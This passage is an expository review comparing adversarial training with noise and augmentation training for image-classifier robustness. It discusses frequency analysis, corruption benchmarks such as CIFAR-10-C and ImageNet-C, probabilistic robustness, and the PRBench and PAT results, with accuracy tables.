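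In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain these losses by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. Fog and changes in contrast mostly alter low frequencies, while random noise affects all frequencies equally. The researchers added one wave pattern at a time, each with an ℓ2 length of 4, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both training methods made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones.

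The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C. AutoAugment trains networks on a variety of image transformations, from which Yin and colleagues removed changes in brightness and contrast.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Speckle noise | 70% | 92% | 82% | 81% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
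| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how results are averaged across corruptions. It raises mean accuracy by about four points, but the adversarially trained network has a mean corruption error of 108, compared with 100 for the ordinary network (lower is better). This measure divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging, so an increase in error counts for more on corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. For example, adversarial training raises the error on images with altered brightness from 5% to 13%, a ratio of about 2.6.

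The frequencies in the training noise don't fully explain which corruptions a network becomes robust to. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise that matched the strength of fog at every frequency. It became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy on images with the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail, but not low frequencies, which carry most of the content of natural images.

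### The strength of the training perturbations

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got better results from Gaussian augmentation by tuning σ and leaving half of each training batch clean. They started from a pretrained ImageNet network, and σ = 0.5 worked best. They also developed adversarial noise training, in which a second network learns the distribution of independent pixel noise that causes the most errors. The noise column in the table gives the median ℓ2 length at which noise in a random direction changes a correct label.

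| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise length | Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of 0.12 | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 39.0 | 41.1% | 39.2% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 75.3% | 74.8 | 49.0% | 49.4% |
| Adversarial noise training | 75.7% | 136.7 | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | – | 58.1% | 29.1% |

Switching from Gaussian augmentation to adversarial noise training raises the noise length by 83% but accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point. At least at this attack size, a network can therefore become much more tolerant of noise while barely improving against attacks.

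The adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one on ImageNet-C, in noise as well as in fog and contrast. Rusak and colleagues give averages with and without the three types of noise, which imply that accuracy in noise fell from about 27% to between 17% and 18%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, adversarial training clearly helped in noise. One likely reason for the drop on ImageNet-C is that the adversarially trained network lost almost 15 points of clean accuracy.

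Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that the effect of adversarial training on corruption accuracy depends strongly on the size of the training attack. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave an accuracy of about 74.6%. Adversarial training with the usual ℓ∞ size of 8/255 gave 73.8%, but with 1/255 it gave 82.7%. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 gave 83.4%, although the corruptions are at least ten times as large. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best ℓ2 size raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. The network that best resists attacks is therefore unlikely to be the best choice for corrupted images.

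Kireev and colleagues also found that a network trained with Gaussian augmentation can overfit to one noise level. Noise with σ = 0.05 has a length close to 2.8 on CIFAR-10, so training on it controls the average loss on a thin shell around each image but not inside that shell. A network trained only on images with this noise had its lowest loss just below σ = 0.05 and a higher loss under weaker or stronger noise. Leaving half the training images clean largely solved the problem and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training didn't have this problem because it covers the whole ball around each image.

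### Measures between the average and the worst case

Random noise tests the average perturbation, and an attack looks for the worst one. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale between the two. If L(r) is the classifier's loss on x + r and r is a random perturbation, the scale uses

(E[L(r)^q])^(1/q)

When q = 1, the measure is the average loss. As q grows, the measure gives more weight to rare failures and approaches the largest loss. For example, if 1% of perturbations give a loss of 10 and the rest give 0.1, the measure is about 0.2 for q = 1, 1.0 for q = 2, 6.3 for q = 10, and 10 in the limit.

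*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) requires a classifier to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. An input passes if at most a share ρ of random perturbations of a given size cause an error. This criterion is close to the noise radius of Fawzi and colleagues with ε = ρ, but uses the true label. One way to train for it is to minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of random draws. With 20 draws and ρ = 10%, CVaR is the average of the two largest losses.

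According to the theoretical analysis in Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a probabilistically robust classifier can be as accurate as the best possible classifier in the high-dimensional settings the thesis considers. Learning one also needs no more training data than ordinary learning, whereas adversarial learning can need arbitrarily more.

The requirement behind these advantages is much weaker than a small ρ suggests. By the ratio calculated earlier for small colour images, tolerating one harmful perturbation in a million allows a flat boundary to be about 12 times closer than tolerating none. In high dimensions, robustness to nearly all perturbations is therefore much closer to average-case robustness than to worst-case robustness.

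### Adversarial training against training for noise

PRBench, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares adversarial training with methods designed to improve probabilistic robustness directly. The table gives results for one architecture on CIFAR-10. The noise changes each pixel by a random amount up to the stated limit, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. AT-PR is a hybrid that runs several attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it.

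| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Still correct in noise of 0.03 | Still correct in noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But the noise columns cover only images that each network labels correctly without noise. The researchers don't regard a stable wrong answer as robustness, but excluding the other images hides the loss of clean accuracy. Multiplying the figures in these columns by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all test images that a network labels correctly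 in noise. At 0.03, this share is 93% for the network trained on uniform noise and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.12, the shares are 66% and 80%.

The comparison at 0.12 also puts the noise-trained network at a disadvantage, because this noise is about four times as strong as the noise it was trained on. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a larger CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.075, which is slightly stronger than uniform noise of 0.12, and it labelled 90.4% of the noisy test images correctly. Training on strong noise can therefore work better than adversarial training when the test noise is also strong.

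Noise training can increase a network's minimal perturbations and still leave its accuracy under AutoAttack at zero, because the attack can change each pixel by about 8/255 and the larger perturbations may still be below this size. In Rusak and colleagues' tests with a much smaller ℓ∞ attack of 0.001, Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy from 18.1% to 28.1%. Measuring the size of the minimal perturbations directly would avoid this dependence on the attack size.

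Adversarial training has other drawbacks. In PRBench, each pass through the training data took 30 seconds, compared with 3 for uniform noise, 61 for CVaR and 160 for AT-PR. The adversarially trained network's accuracy in noise of 0.03 also dropped more between training and test images, by 11.4 percentage points compared with 4.8 for the network trained on uniform noise.

### When the two quantities move in opposite directions

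*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) presents PAT, a method that improves noise tolerance but reduces robustness to attacks. Its training attack adds random noise at every step, so it produces varied adversarial examples instead of always searching for the worst one. The table compares PAT with other methods on CIFAR-10, all using the same architecture. FGSM training uses the fast gradient sign method, and MART treats misclassified inputs separately.

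| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Still correct in noise of scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0% | 16.4% |
| FGSM | 87.2% | 0.01% | 59.9% |
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| MART | 78.6% | 51.3% | 78.3% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 32.5% | 80.6% |

Across the whole table, networks that are more robust to attacks tend to tolerate more noise. But of the seven adversarial training methods in the full comparison that resisted PGD at all, PAT had the highest noise tolerance and the lowest accuracy under attack. The correlation therefore depends on which models are included. It will be strong in a collection with many ordinary networks, but may be absent or even negative among adversarially trained ones.

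PAT's accuracy under attack is 13 points lower than that of PGD training, though its creators call the loss nominal. The gain under noise is less than four points here but larger on CIFAR-100, from 46.9% to 59.8%.

The theory behind PAT does not explain why its training examples should be adversarial. The paper proves a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and derives the method from it. When one writes out the terms of the bound, most of them cancel, leaving

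share of errors in noise ≤ (average loss in noise) / (smallest loss at which an error occurs)

By Markov's inequality, the average loss limits the error rate. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an error has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so an average loss of 0.069 guarantees an error rate of at most 10%. Gaussian augmentation is the most direct way to improve this bound because it minimises the average loss in noise.

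In theory, PAT reaches the same objective by giving less weight to adversarial examples with a high loss, but in practice it keeps the weights almost equal to avoid ignoring hard images. At the suggested setting of 0.001, a difference of 5 in the loss changes an image's weight by only 0.5%. Removing the weights lowered the share in noise from 80.6% to 79.8% on CIFAR-10 and left it almost unchanged on CIFAR-100 with the same architecture. Most of PAT's advantage over PGD training in these tests therefore seems to come from its more varied adversarial examples.
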